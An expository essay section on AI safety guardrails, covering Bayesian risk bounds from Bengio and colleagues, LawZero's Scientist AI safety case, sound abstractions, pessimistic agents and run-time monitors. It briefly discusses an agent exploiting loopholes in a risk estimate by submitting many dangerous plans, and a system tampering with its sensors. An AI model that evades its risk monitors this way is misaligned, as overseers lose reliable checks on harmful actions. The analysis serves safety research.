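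To prove this, Bengio and colleagues track W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's weight. Each observation multiplies W by the ensemble's probability for that observation divided by the true theory's probability for it. The average of this ratio is found by multiplying it by the true theory's probability for each observation possible under that theory, then adding the results. The true theory's probabilities cancel, leaving the ensemble's probabilities, which add up to at most 1. W therefore does not grow on average, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't grow on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.

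The verifier then ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in this set at all times. When the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate in the set.

For the battery, an α of 0.01 keeps all three models, while an α of 0.02 drops the capped one. With α at 0.01, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if the true model had a prior of more than 20%, even though this α keeps models with weights as low as about 1%. If the capped model is true and had a prior of 1%, α has to be below 0.0005. The designer must choose α without knowing which model is true, and therefore without knowing which prior the condition refers to.

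Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which takes the largest product of weight and harm across all the theories and divides it by δ · P(τ*). With the same figures, the bound is 0.005 / 0.0005 = 10, which does not constrain a probability, since probabilities never exceed 1.

The second theorem does help with the problem that defeated the first. Readings below 40 °C neither raise nor lower the capped model's weight relative to the other two. If somebody has included a danger in the ensemble, it therefore stays there until evidence counts against it, and the worst-case rule continues to account for it. A single model that an AI fits to the records doesn't offer this protection.

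The same mechanism can cover faulty sensors. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. The two agree as long as the sensors work, so with a small enough α both stay in the set. If the specification counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the verifier can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the theory about recordings, since the system receives only recordings.

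### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, known as a bandit. Ten binary features describe each arm, and a hidden string of ten binary digits determines which features add to the reward. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible strings, updates the weights after each pull, and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

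The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at about the average reward of the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The researchers tested several guardrails, which block an arm when the estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit C. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail.

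A guardrail with perfect knowledge of the world can still be unsafe if its risk limit, C, is too high. One guardrail was given the true string, which a real guardrail would not have. Explosions almost never happened when C was small, but they happened often at C = 0.1 because small risks add up over repeated pulls. With a 10% risk on each pull, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%.

Averaging over the posterior prevented explosions when C was small. With a larger C, the agent exploded often and generally earned less than it did with the cheating guardrail. The worst-case set's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the set blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little, but when α was close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent exploded often. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes a little better and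 sometimes worse. The rule from the first theorem, whose assumptions the bandit violates, was as restrictive as the set with a small α.

The researchers also checked how often the set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. When α was large, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But the good overall figure came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The theorem guarantees little here, because with 1,024 equally weighted strings its guarantee disappears once α reaches 1/1,024.

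The true string was always among the candidates, so the experiment only shows how cautious the rules are when their central assumption holds.

### The Scientist AI programme

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a complete system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would hold a Bayesian posterior over theories, because data usually have several plausible explanations and a system that settles on one becomes overconfident. It should give the most weight to theories that are consistent with the data and simple, for example in having a short description.

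Bengio's nonprofit LawZero released a formal safety case in July 2026 and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish facts from reports, so a pump manual would enter as "the manufacturer stated that the pump has no limit", and the Predictor would still have to estimate how likely that statement is to be true. Training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which is meant to leave it without an incentive to deceive.

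A guardrail around the Predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. For an agent's actions, the comparison would be with a safe default. This guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of the average rather than searching for the most cautious theory, but comparing odds can make it stricter than a fixed limit. Running the battery at full power carries a 0.518% risk of overheating. If 70% power carries a 0.01% risk, full power raises the odds about 52-fold. A guardrail that allows at most a tenfold increase would block full power, even though the risk is below 1%.

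The main theorem addresses a different worry from the one about missing models. Training might produce a Predictor that departs from the posterior in a way that lets harm through. Bengio and colleagues group Predictors into bands with similar training error and prove:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the bound on the share after training is one in a million. The proof is short because it assumes that a finite C_bad exists. The argument that both numbers are small is informal, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

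Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so a dangerous Predictor would have to approve 10,000 bad answers. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't assume independence and the figure is only illustrative.

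Mistakes in the posterior need no such coordination, because a single missing fact about the pump can produce a wrong approval every evening. The theorem does not count these mistakes, because it also uses the posterior's probability of harm to define a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor that accurately reproduced a posterior lacking the relevant hazard would pass as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the data allow the posterior to capture the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that guarding each answer with the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable, since many small risks can add up, as they did for the bandits.

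In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that people could trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, because it might withhold knowledge but would not lie. He also told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could be used to train an agent with similar guarantees. Honesty would prevent a predictor from lying about a danger it knew about, but it can still be confidently wrong about a danger that its theories omit.

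### When the true model is missing

Suppose the battery's coolant pump has a cut-out that no model in the ensemble includes. To protect its motor, the pump switches itself off after ten minutes at full output. It otherwise behaves as in the capped model. When the battery runs at full power from a cold start, the pump reaches full output after 70 minutes and stops at 80 minutes. The cells pass 55 °C at 115 minutes.

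The average for tonight's request is still 0.518% and the worst case is still 50%, because the verifier calculates both from the same three models. The worst-case rule happens to block the request because of the capped model. It would not block a request for exactly two hours at full power, because all three models predict that the cells would stay below 46 °C unless a rare fault occurs. Both rules would allow that request, and the cells would reach 57 °C. This is the same two-hour run that would otherwise distinguish the proportional model from the capped one.

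Both theorems exclude this case by assumption. The first proof divides by the weight of the true theory, which is zero here. The second requires a positive α smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, which is impossible when that prior is zero.

An ensemble can give a safe answer without containing an exactly true model. A cruder model in which the pump stops at 40 °C would be false, but it would have blocked the two-hour run. Such a model is adequate for the specification, though the theorems do not show that an ensemble will contain one or that Bayes' rule will preserve its weight.

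What Bayes' rule does preserve depends on the data. In the battery's case the existing readings fit all three models perfectly, so the posterior has no means of registering that something is missing. When the data do conflict with every candidate, Bengio and colleagues note that the weight moves to the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Robert Berk, a statistician, had established results of this kind in 1966. Relative entropy measures how much worse a theory predicts the data than the truth does, on average:

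D(τ* ‖ τ) = average of log [P_τ*(Z) / P_τ(Z)], with Z drawn from τ*

This average covers all observations and counts the dangerous ones no more than the rest. Suppose a pump stalls in one reading out of 1,000. One model predicts ordinary temperatures perfectly but puts the chance of a stall at one in a million. Another has the right chance of a stall but predicts temperatures 0.2 degrees too high, with random noise of 1 degree. The relative entropy is about 0.006 per reading for the first model and 0.02 for the second. After 10,000 readings, or five weeks, the model that nearly ignores stalls will almost certainly have practically all the weight, even though the pump has stalled about ten times.

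The weights may also fail to settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only theories with any weight are that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. If these theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, then after 55 heads and 45 tails the posterior favours the first by about 58 to 1. A later run of tails can favour the second just as strongly, and the posterior keeps swinging between them forever. At either extreme, a verifier that looked only at the current weights would find near certainty in a false theory.

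Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that when every candidate model is wrong, Bayesian inference can favour the ones that predict worse. In their simulations with linear models, about half of the data points had no noise, while every candidate assumed equal noise everywhere. The posterior favoured complicated curves over the simple curve that predicted best. Their remedy raises the probability of the data to a power below 1, so each observation changes the weights less. This can keep the posterior from favouring bad candidates, but it cannot add a model that is missing from the set.

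### Why models from one AI can share omissions

Adding models helps most when they omit different things. Suppose an AI writes ten models of the battery and each has a 50% chance of leaving out the pump's cut-out. If these omissions are independent, the chance that all ten leave it out is about 0.1%. But if there is a 30% chance that nothing the AI has read mentions the cut-out, the chance that all ten leave it out is at least 30%, and even a thousand models would not bring it below that.

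The AI-written games described earlier give some reason to expect shared errors. When a language model wrote three models of a game that were equivalent to one another, all three usually differed from the reference. Agreement among models from one source was therefore weak evidence that they were right, though asking for varied models might have produced more variety.

Repetition can also distort the weights. If an AI writes nine versions of the proportional model in different words and one capped model, and the designer gives all ten the same prior, the capped model starts at 10%. With 99 versions, it starts at 1%. The extra versions contain no new evidence about the pump, but they can push the weight of the capped model, which provides the only useful warning, below the verifier's threshold.

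Scientist AI might have the same problem within a single system. LawZero describes it as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. In the safety case, the Explainer proposes statements that might explain the data, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. An accurate Predictor can reject a false explanation, but it can't weigh the cut-out as an explanation until the Explainer proposes it.

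### Errors in estimating the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a rich set of theories, so a practical system would estimate it with a neural network or random sampling. Small errors in the estimate matter because the warning often comes from an unlikely theory. If the estimate misses the capped model, the calculated average risk of tonight's request falls from 0.518% to 0.018%, and the calculated worst case falls from 50% to 0.1%.

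If the system draws 100 theories at random according to their weights, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the capped model. It needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. A search aimed at harmful theories would be more efficient, but Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set for their second theorem is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

The 2026 safety case handles such errors with a safety margin. If the estimate could be off by half a percentage point, a verifier with a 1% limit should block any request with an estimated risk above 0.5%, which includes tonight's. But it is hard to know how large the error can be. Bengio and colleagues assume that, on the kinds of question that occur in use, the Predictor approaches the posterior as training continues. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training it may still be overconfident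 on rare questions.

An agent could seek out those questions. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that the AI proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. If the estimate wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 1,000, and an agent submits 10,000 dangerous plans, about ten will pass.

### What the replies can repair

Bengio and colleagues address the worry about missing models mainly by making the set of models broad. In the safety case, they assume that the set contains at least one correct causal model, and they support this by allowing models of any length in language, mathematics or computer code. Every known scientific theory could be written in this form. A set that broad would contain a model of the pump with its cut-out, even if no engineer had thought of it.

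But the broader the set, the smaller the prior of each model in it. A prior that prefers short descriptions halves a model's weight for every additional bit. If describing the cut-out takes 20 more bits, the model starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same model without it. To keep it in the set with 95% confidence, α would have to be below 5 in 100 million, even if the shorter model had all the remaining weight. Such a set would also include equally short models in which harmless actions cause disasters, so the verifier would block nearly everything, as it did for the bandits. A broad prior therefore satisfies the theorem's assumption, but the result isn't useful unless data can eliminate these false alarms. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against some of the models that cause them.

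A designer can also add a hypothesis that none of the models is right, but someone then has to decide what it predicts. If it has a weight of 1% and predicts that every action will certainly cause harm, no action passes a 1% limit under either rule. A more useful version varies the weight by action, with a tiny weight for power levels the utility has used for years and a larger one for higher levels. This stops the calculated risk from falling below the designer's doubt about the list of models. But the designer sets these weights by judgement, and one who sees no reason for doubt will set them too low.

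The same "none of these" hypothesis can serve as an alarm if it spreads its predictions evenly over, say, 50 degrees. When the pump cuts out, the next temperature is about 1.5 degrees higher than the three models predict. If the thermometer's usual error is 0.2 degrees, this one reading multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by more than ten billion. However, each ordinary reading divides those odds by about 60, so ten of them beforehand would more than cancel the gain. The designer therefore has to restore the hypothesis's odds at every step, so that it in effect tests whether something has just gone wrong.

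Independent modellers directly address the omissions that the models share. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". Two AI systems from different companies would be only partially independent, because they may have learned from the same manuals and would read the same temperature records. An engineer who opens the pump's housing has a different source of information and could find the cut-out in minutes. This kind of check costs more than a second AI, and it would still miss hazards that no source mentions and no inspector would look for.

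Updating an ensemble after deployment can correct it, but only if the evidence arrives in time to prevent harm. In the two-hour run, the first abnormal reading comes at 85 minutes, half an hour before the cells pass 55 °C. A controller that cut the power immediately would keep them near 43 °C. Scientist AI could use such a reading as context for its next prediction, although under the safety case, results from deployment can enter the training data only for a later version. The controller has half an hour to act because the cells heat slowly. If a hazard does its damage within one five-minute step, the first reading that contradicts the ensemble comes after the harm.

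## Whether conservative bounds can cover what a model leaves out

An ensemble of models can miss a danger that nobody wrote into any of them. Another approach is to use one deliberately loose model, which allows everything the real system can do and some things it cannot. If nothing harmful can happen in this model, nothing harmful can happen in reality. The model can be wrong in almost every detail, provided it never rules out anything the real system can do.

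### Sound abstraction

Engineers call such a model an over-approximation, or a sound abstraction, of the system. Suppose an engineer describes the grid battery's current state in the model's terms, and the model computes every state the battery might be in five minutes later. She then waits five minutes and describes the real battery in the same terms. The model is sound if this second description is always among the possibilities it computed.

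Dalrymple and colleagues write this condition as

f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g

where

- f: X → ΔX is the detailed dynamics, which takes a state in X to a probability distribution over the next state;
- a: X → P(A) links each detailed state to the simplified states that can stand for it (A is the set of simplified states here, not of actions);
- g: A → ΔA is the dynamics of the simplified model.

The sign ⨟ means "do the left one, then the right one", and ⪯ means that the left side allows only what the right side allows.

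For the battery, the detailed state would include the temperature of every cell and the flow in every pipe. The simplified state is just x, the number of degrees by which the cells are warmer than the incoming coolant. Suppose the model gives a range for the next x that is wide enough to include both the proportional and the capped model:

0.9x + 2u ≤ x_next ≤ 0.9x + 2u + 0.1·max(0, x − 15)

At x = 20 and full power, the range for the next x is 20 to 20.5. If the real value of θ is 0.05, the next x is 20.25, which is inside that range. If the real x stays inside the range at every temperature and power level, every run of the real battery is also a run of the model. A proof that no run of the model takes x above 30 then covers the real battery too.

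The verifier can reject a plan that is safe. If θ is 0.05, the cells would level off at 50 °C, and the battery could safely run at full power indefinitely. The verifier would still reject this plan, because the range includes the capped model, in which the cells overheat. Conservative bounds cause false alarms like this because they allow behavior that cannot happen in the real world.

Soundness is a claim about f, and nobody has a formula for the f of a real battery. If the pump has the cut-out described earlier and switches itself off, x goes from 20 to 22 in one step, so the range is not sound. Mathematicians can prove that one model is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one, but they must then ask whether the detailed model is sound.

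### Covering causes that nobody has thought of

A loose bound can nevertheless protect against a mechanism that no candidate model contains. Suppose the model's author drops the cooling term altogether and assumes only that the coolant never warms the cells. If T is the cells' temperature in °C, the model becomes

T_next ≤ T + 2u

The power-limiting program described earlier can then cap every request at

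u_max = (55 − T) / 2

This allows full power up to 53 °C and no power at 55 °C, so in this model the cells cannot go above 55 °C whatever the pump does. The proof covers the pump's limit at high temperatures, a heatwave that warms the coolant, and the cut-out that was missing from the ensemble. It also covers a leak or a blocked pipe, even if the author considered neither, because these faults affect the cells only through the cooling.

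The extra caution reduces power only slightly here. If the capped model is true, the limiter designed for that model allows 43 steps of full power from a cold start, while this one allows 40. Both then settle at 75% power, so the utility loses 15 minutes of full power in an evening.

The bound works because someone has established how fast the battery can heat and the program reads a thermometer at every step. But a damaged lithium-ion cell can heat itself through chemical reactions even at zero power, and a thermometer that reads three degrees low would let the cells reach 58 °C. So a conservative bound covers an unforeseen cause only if that cause acts through a quantity that someone has bounded correctly.

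### People as sets of possible behaviours

Human behaviour is harder to bound than the behaviour of a pump. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model allow for a set of possible human behaviours by using nondeterminism, which in computer science means listing what may happen without assigning probabilities. Some of these behaviours may themselves involve chance, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

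For example, a model might allow a technician visiting the container to open the door, close the coolant valve or leave without touching anything. Nobody has to predict which, because the proof must hold in each case. But if the technician unplugs the thermometer to clean it, and the author did not include that action, the proof does not apply. The author could allow any behaviour, but then the verifier could prove very little, because the allowed behaviour would include setting fire to the container.

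Designers can limit this drawback by using a looser model only for the most important requirements. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car follows a full set of rules in the driving scenarios its designers have modelled. Outside those scenarios, a backup system maintains a smaller core of safety rules, using a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The designers could then assume fairly normal traffic when they prove that the car obeys every traffic law, and allow much stranger behaviour when they prove that it can stop.

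### Ranges of probability

A model can bound the risk of a rare fault only if it includes information about how likely the fault is. If it specifies only that a pump may seize at any moment, the worst case is that the pump seizes at once, and no bound on the risk follows. The usual model for decisions that involve chance is a Markov decision process, which lists the states of a system, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. It assumes that these probabilities are known exactly, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to relax that assumption.

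A robust Markov decision process replaces exact probabilities with a set of candidates. In the simplest version, an interval Markov decision process, each probability has a lower and an upper bound. The model assigns no likelihoods to the values between the bounds, so it represents Knightian uncertainty about the probabilities.

Suppose the pump has a chance p of seizing in each five-minute step, so the chance of at least one seizure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The utility will accept at most a 10% chance of a seizure over 100 steps, or about eight hours. An AI estimates from the records that p is 0.0005, but a careful author would say only that p is at most 0.002. Suppose the true value is 0.004.

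| Chance of a seizure per step | Chance over 100 steps | Longest run within the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (the estimate) | 4.9% | 210 steps |
| 0.002 (upper end of the interval) | 18.1% | 52 steps |
| 0.004 (the true value) | 33.0% | 26 steps |

A verifier that uses the estimate approves the plan, but one that uses the interval has to assume the worst value in it and so rejects the plan. An average with a weight of 90% on 0.0005 and 10% on 0.002 would give 6.2%, and the plan would pass. Using the interval cuts the longest run the verifier can approve from 210 steps to 52, even if the pump is as reliable as the estimate suggests.

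The interval also fails to protect the utility when the true value lies outside it. The verifier rejected a plan that would have had a 33% chance of a seizure, but it approves a run of 52 steps, which has an 18.8% chance, almost twice the limit. The proof is still correct because it covers only values of p up to 0.002.

Raising the upper end to 0.004 would solve this problem and cut the longest run to 26 steps. But a worse pump is always conceivable, and if p could be as high as 1, the verifier could never approve any step. The author needs evidence about the pump, such as a count of seizures in trials, to decide where to set the upper end, because a general policy of caution doesn't determine it.

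### Planning against an adversary

Suilen and colleagues describe the worst-case calculation as a game. The agent chooses actions to increase its reward, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses probabilities from the permitted set to reduce it. A computer can solve many such games by repeating one update for every state s until the values settle:

V_new(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over P of Σ P(s′)·V(s′) ]

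Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, V(s′) is the current estimate of the reward the agent can still get from the next state s′, and P ranges over the probabilities allowed for s and a. The result is a lower bound on the reward the agent can expect if the true probabilities are among those allowed.

The inner minimum is easy to find when each probability is given as an interval. Suppose the pump's probability of running normally in the next step is between 0.96 and 0.99, of being partly blocked between 0.01 and 0.03, and of seizing between 0.001 and 0.002. The computer first gives every outcome its lower bound, which adds up to 0.971. It then assigns the remaining 0.029 to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. Seizing gets another 0.001 and partial blockage another 0.02, which leaves 0.008 for normal running. The worst case is therefore 0.002 for seizing,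 0.03 for partial blockage and 0.968 for normal running.

The more freedom nature has, the more cautious the result. In one of the survey's examples, two actions depend on the same unknown probability, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A high value is bad for one action and a low value is bad for the other. If nature can pick the value after seeing the action, the agent is guaranteed an expected reward of only 55. If nature has to pick without seeing the action, the worst value it can pick for the agent is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75. A pump's properties do not change in response to the controller's latest request, so a guarantee of 55 would be needlessly low.

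The more accurate calculation can be much harder. If the uncertainty about each state and action is separate from the rest, and any blend of two permitted distributions is also permitted, a computer can evaluate a policy in polynomial time. If the uncertainties in different states depend on one another, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Modellers can ignore these dependencies to get an answer, but the worst case can then include combinations of values that could never occur together, and the verifier will reject more plans.

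Standard methods also require all the models in the set to allow the same transitions. If one model gives zero probability to the pump switching itself off, all the others must too. Suilen and colleagues mention methods for interval models that avoid this restriction, but even these need a list of states. Widening an interval can correct a bad estimate for a fault on the list, but it cannot add a state that the author left out.

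Another problem with a learned model is that the agent using it keeps changing. Delgrange writes that current estimates of the error in learned abstractions are conservative but often static. They assume that new data will resemble the old, or that the agent has already explored every state. As the agent improves, it may reach states where neither assumption holds, and the calculated error does not reflect this. One remedy he discusses, safe policy improvement, accepts a new policy only if it beats the old one under every model consistent with the data. This works for small problems, but it needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general ones.

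### Starting from the laws of physics

The most ambitious way to establish soundness is to prove that a model over-approximates the laws of physics, which is level 4 on the scale of world models described earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics is unfinished but see good reason to think the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. The specification would have to require the system to stay within those domains. Because the computation would be immense, they suggest building models in layers, just as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

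Omohundro defended the premise of this plan in the debate over Dickson's critique. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim excludes black holes, the early universe and energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so the battery is well within the energies the claim covers.

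One critic offered to bet against this. Nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for most everyday events, so a conflict between the theory and, say, turbulence could go unnoticed. Astronomers could dismiss small errors in Newton's predictions as noise until they had the theory of relativity. The critic also argued that engineers choose different approximations for each application and often base them on measurements rather than deeper theory. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes into unusual kinds of ice under pressure.

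A defender of Carroll's claim, who had worked on molecular simulations, thought the freezing of water supported the claim instead. Gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force have no noticeable effect on freezing. The strong nuclear force holds the nuclei together, and physicists have to approximate it because direct simulations had reached only about two nuclear particles, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. The rest is the behaviour of nuclei, electrons and light. Physicists have tested the theory of that behaviour by measuring its central constant in two very different ways, and the results agree to about one part in 100 million. The defender concluded that a computer of unlimited power could calculate the right freezing point from the Standard Model alone. Physicists know what real calculations leave out and why.

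Both can be right, because one is describing what follows from the theory in principle and the other what anyone can derive in practice. The defender conceded that the critic was probably right about formal verification. A level 4 model needs the derivation itself, with a proven limit on the error at every layer, and physicists' approximations generally lack such limits. For example, the main method for calculating the band gap, a basic electrical property of semiconductors, gave values that were too small for decades. The defender took this as a sign of honesty, since researchers had not adjusted their results to fit. But it also means that a well-founded approximation can have errors that people discover by measuring.

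The engineer cannot tell from physical law whether the utility's pump has a cut-out, but can derive separate bounds from it. Conservation of energy, for instance, limits how much the cells can warm in five minutes, and applying it requires no atomic simulation. However, the engineer must count all the energy that could turn into heat, and charged cells store far more than they give off as heat in normal use. A bound that includes all of it would be sound but too loose to permit anything. The bound of 2 degrees per step is useful, but it assumes the cells are undamaged.

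### What holds in every possible world

At level 5, the verifier needs no world model because the specification holds in all possible worlds. A specification about outcomes, such as the temperature of the cells, cannot meet this requirement, because in some possible world the cells catch fire even at zero power and no controller can keep them below 55 °C. Level 5 therefore allows only specifications about how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

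Some properties of this kind are still valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a computer that never accepts a login without the correct password, and of AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a certain date. A proof could show that such a chip stops when its position signal or clock gives a forbidden value, but whether the signal is genuine depends on the world outside the chip.

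Proofs about a program's outputs also need a small model of the hardware, because their guarantees hold only if the computer runs the program correctly. The value of these proofs depends on how closely the output is tied to the harm. A ban on listed pathogens therefore works better for a DNA synthesiser than a ban on certain words would for a chatbot.

Designers can also make the specification, rather than the model, conservative. Dalrymple and colleagues mention proposals to require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a condition is meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. But it rules out much useful work, including running a battery.

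### An agent that avoids what has never happened

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) look for a way to avoid dangers that no designer has described. They object that robust planning needs approximate knowledge of every transition probability, which requires someone to have already observed the failures the plan is supposed to prevent. Their own agent is an idealised learner that is cautious about anything new.

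The agent gives Bayesian weights to a countable set of world models. At each step it selects the models with the largest weights until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models, so a β closer to 1 makes it more pessimistic. A mentor, who could be a human, sometimes chooses the action instead. The agent defers to the mentor when, according to its sampled models, the mentor could earn much more, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

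Cohen and Hutter prove that if some event E has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. Let μ be the true world. The proof introduces a copy, μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, both predict the same observations equally well, so the data cannot lower the copy's weight relative to that of the true model. If the copy is among the models the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

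1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the copy's weight at the start. If that weight is one in a million, 95% confidence requires a β of at least 0.99999995. A long period of watching the mentor first can increase the weight of the true model, but the ratio between the copy's weight and the true model's stays the same until E happens.

In the battery's case, E could be a request for more than 70% power, which the utility has never made. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would not make that request, so it would not run the cells hot and trigger the pump's cut-out, even though its designers had never heard of the cut-out. Nobody would have to tell the agent which event to avoid. But the agent would be just as reluctant to use full power with a perfect pump, because the theorem applies equally to harmful and useful novelties.

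The agent can still improve on its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails with equal probability, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

These results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the candidates the agent considers, and that the true reward always stays above some fixed positive amount. They also assume that a program can recognise E within the computing limits that define the set of world models. Cohen and Hutter argue that this set can be so broad that it is safe to assume it includes the true world. With a set that broad, however, nobody can compute the weights, and they offer no practical algorithm for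 a powerful agent.

The theorem also covers only events that the history and the agent's latest action together determine. It doesn't apply if the agent makes a familiar request and the pump then fails by chance. The theorem doesn't stop the mentor from causing E either. The agent can learn that E is harmless only if the mentor causes it and the rewards continue, which rules out the copy. An operator must therefore run the battery above 70% power before the agent will, and the operator's first run could set off the cut-out.

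## How much staged testing can establish

Staged testing exposes a model's errors in the real world while little is at stake, whereas ensembles and loose bounds try to allow for them in advance. Developers first test a system in simulation, then in limited trials, and then in short deployments under human supervision. During these deployments, a program called a run-time monitor compares each observation with the world model and hands control to a simple backup when the two disagree. Ammann wants the Safeguarded AI programme to develop such monitors as an additional layer of defence.

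For example, the utility whose grid battery has never exceeded 70% power could run it at 80% for four hours while an engineer watches. If the proportional model is right, the cells warm from 39 °C to 41 °C and stay there. If the capped model is right about the limit on the pump's output, the cells reach 44 °C and are still warming when the trial ends.

The trial would also expose the pump's cut-out, which no model in the ensemble included. The pump would stop after 45 minutes, the next reading would be 1.5 degrees too high, and the engineer would have about 45 minutes to act before the cells passed 55 °C. The great advantage of testing over the other two replies is that nobody needs to have thought of the cut-out, because the trial uses the real pump.

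### Building a monitor from a proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand may check the wrong things. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from a model that someone has already proved safe. Their running example is a water tank. Let w be the amount of water in litres, m the tank's capacity, and f the flow in litres per second, with a negative f draining the tank. A controller measures the water and sets the flow, and at most c seconds pass before it does so again. The model repeats two moves:

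- the controller chooses any flow with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − w)/c;
- the water then changes at the rate f for a time t of at most c seconds, and never falls below zero.

The tank cannot overflow in this model, because c seconds of the largest permitted inflow add exactly m − w litres. The real tank might still overflow if a valve sticks or the controller's software breaks the rule.

A ModelPlex monitor checks whether each change from one measurement to the next is consistent with the model. An alarm triggered when w exceeded m would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer derive the ModelPlex monitor in three steps.

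1. They write a formula which states that at least one run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. This is the right condition, but a computer cannot evaluate it quickly, because it contains the whole model with its loop, its free choices and its differential equation.
2. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X replaces each part of the model with arithmetic. The controller's choice becomes a limit on f, and the differential equation becomes its solution. Each replacement is a step in a proof that the arithmetic implies the original formula.
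3. While the tank operates, a small program puts the measured values into the arithmetic.

For the tank, the arithmetic is:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − w_old)/c

w_new = w_old + f·t

w_old ≥ 0, w_new ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ c

Deriving the monitor's lines by proof prevents mistakes. For example, a person might write t = 0 in the monitor because the model sets its clock to zero just before the water starts to flow. By the next measurement the clock has been running, so t is above zero.

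Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 95. Every ten seconds, the controller chooses how fast to let water in, up to 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the tank should contain 99 litres ten seconds later. A reading of 99.5 contradicts the equation, so the monitor raises an alarm before the tank overflows. A practical monitor needs to tolerate small differences, because water in real pipes does not follow the equation exactly.

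If all the lines hold, some run of the model could produce the measured change. The earlier proof shows that every run from a safe start ends safely, so the tank is safe at the new measurement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time. The completed argument uses measurements of the real system as well as the proof about the model.

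A check on what has just happened may come too late. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two monitors. One compares each command with the controller's rule before the valves move. The other, a prediction monitor, checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next decision if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

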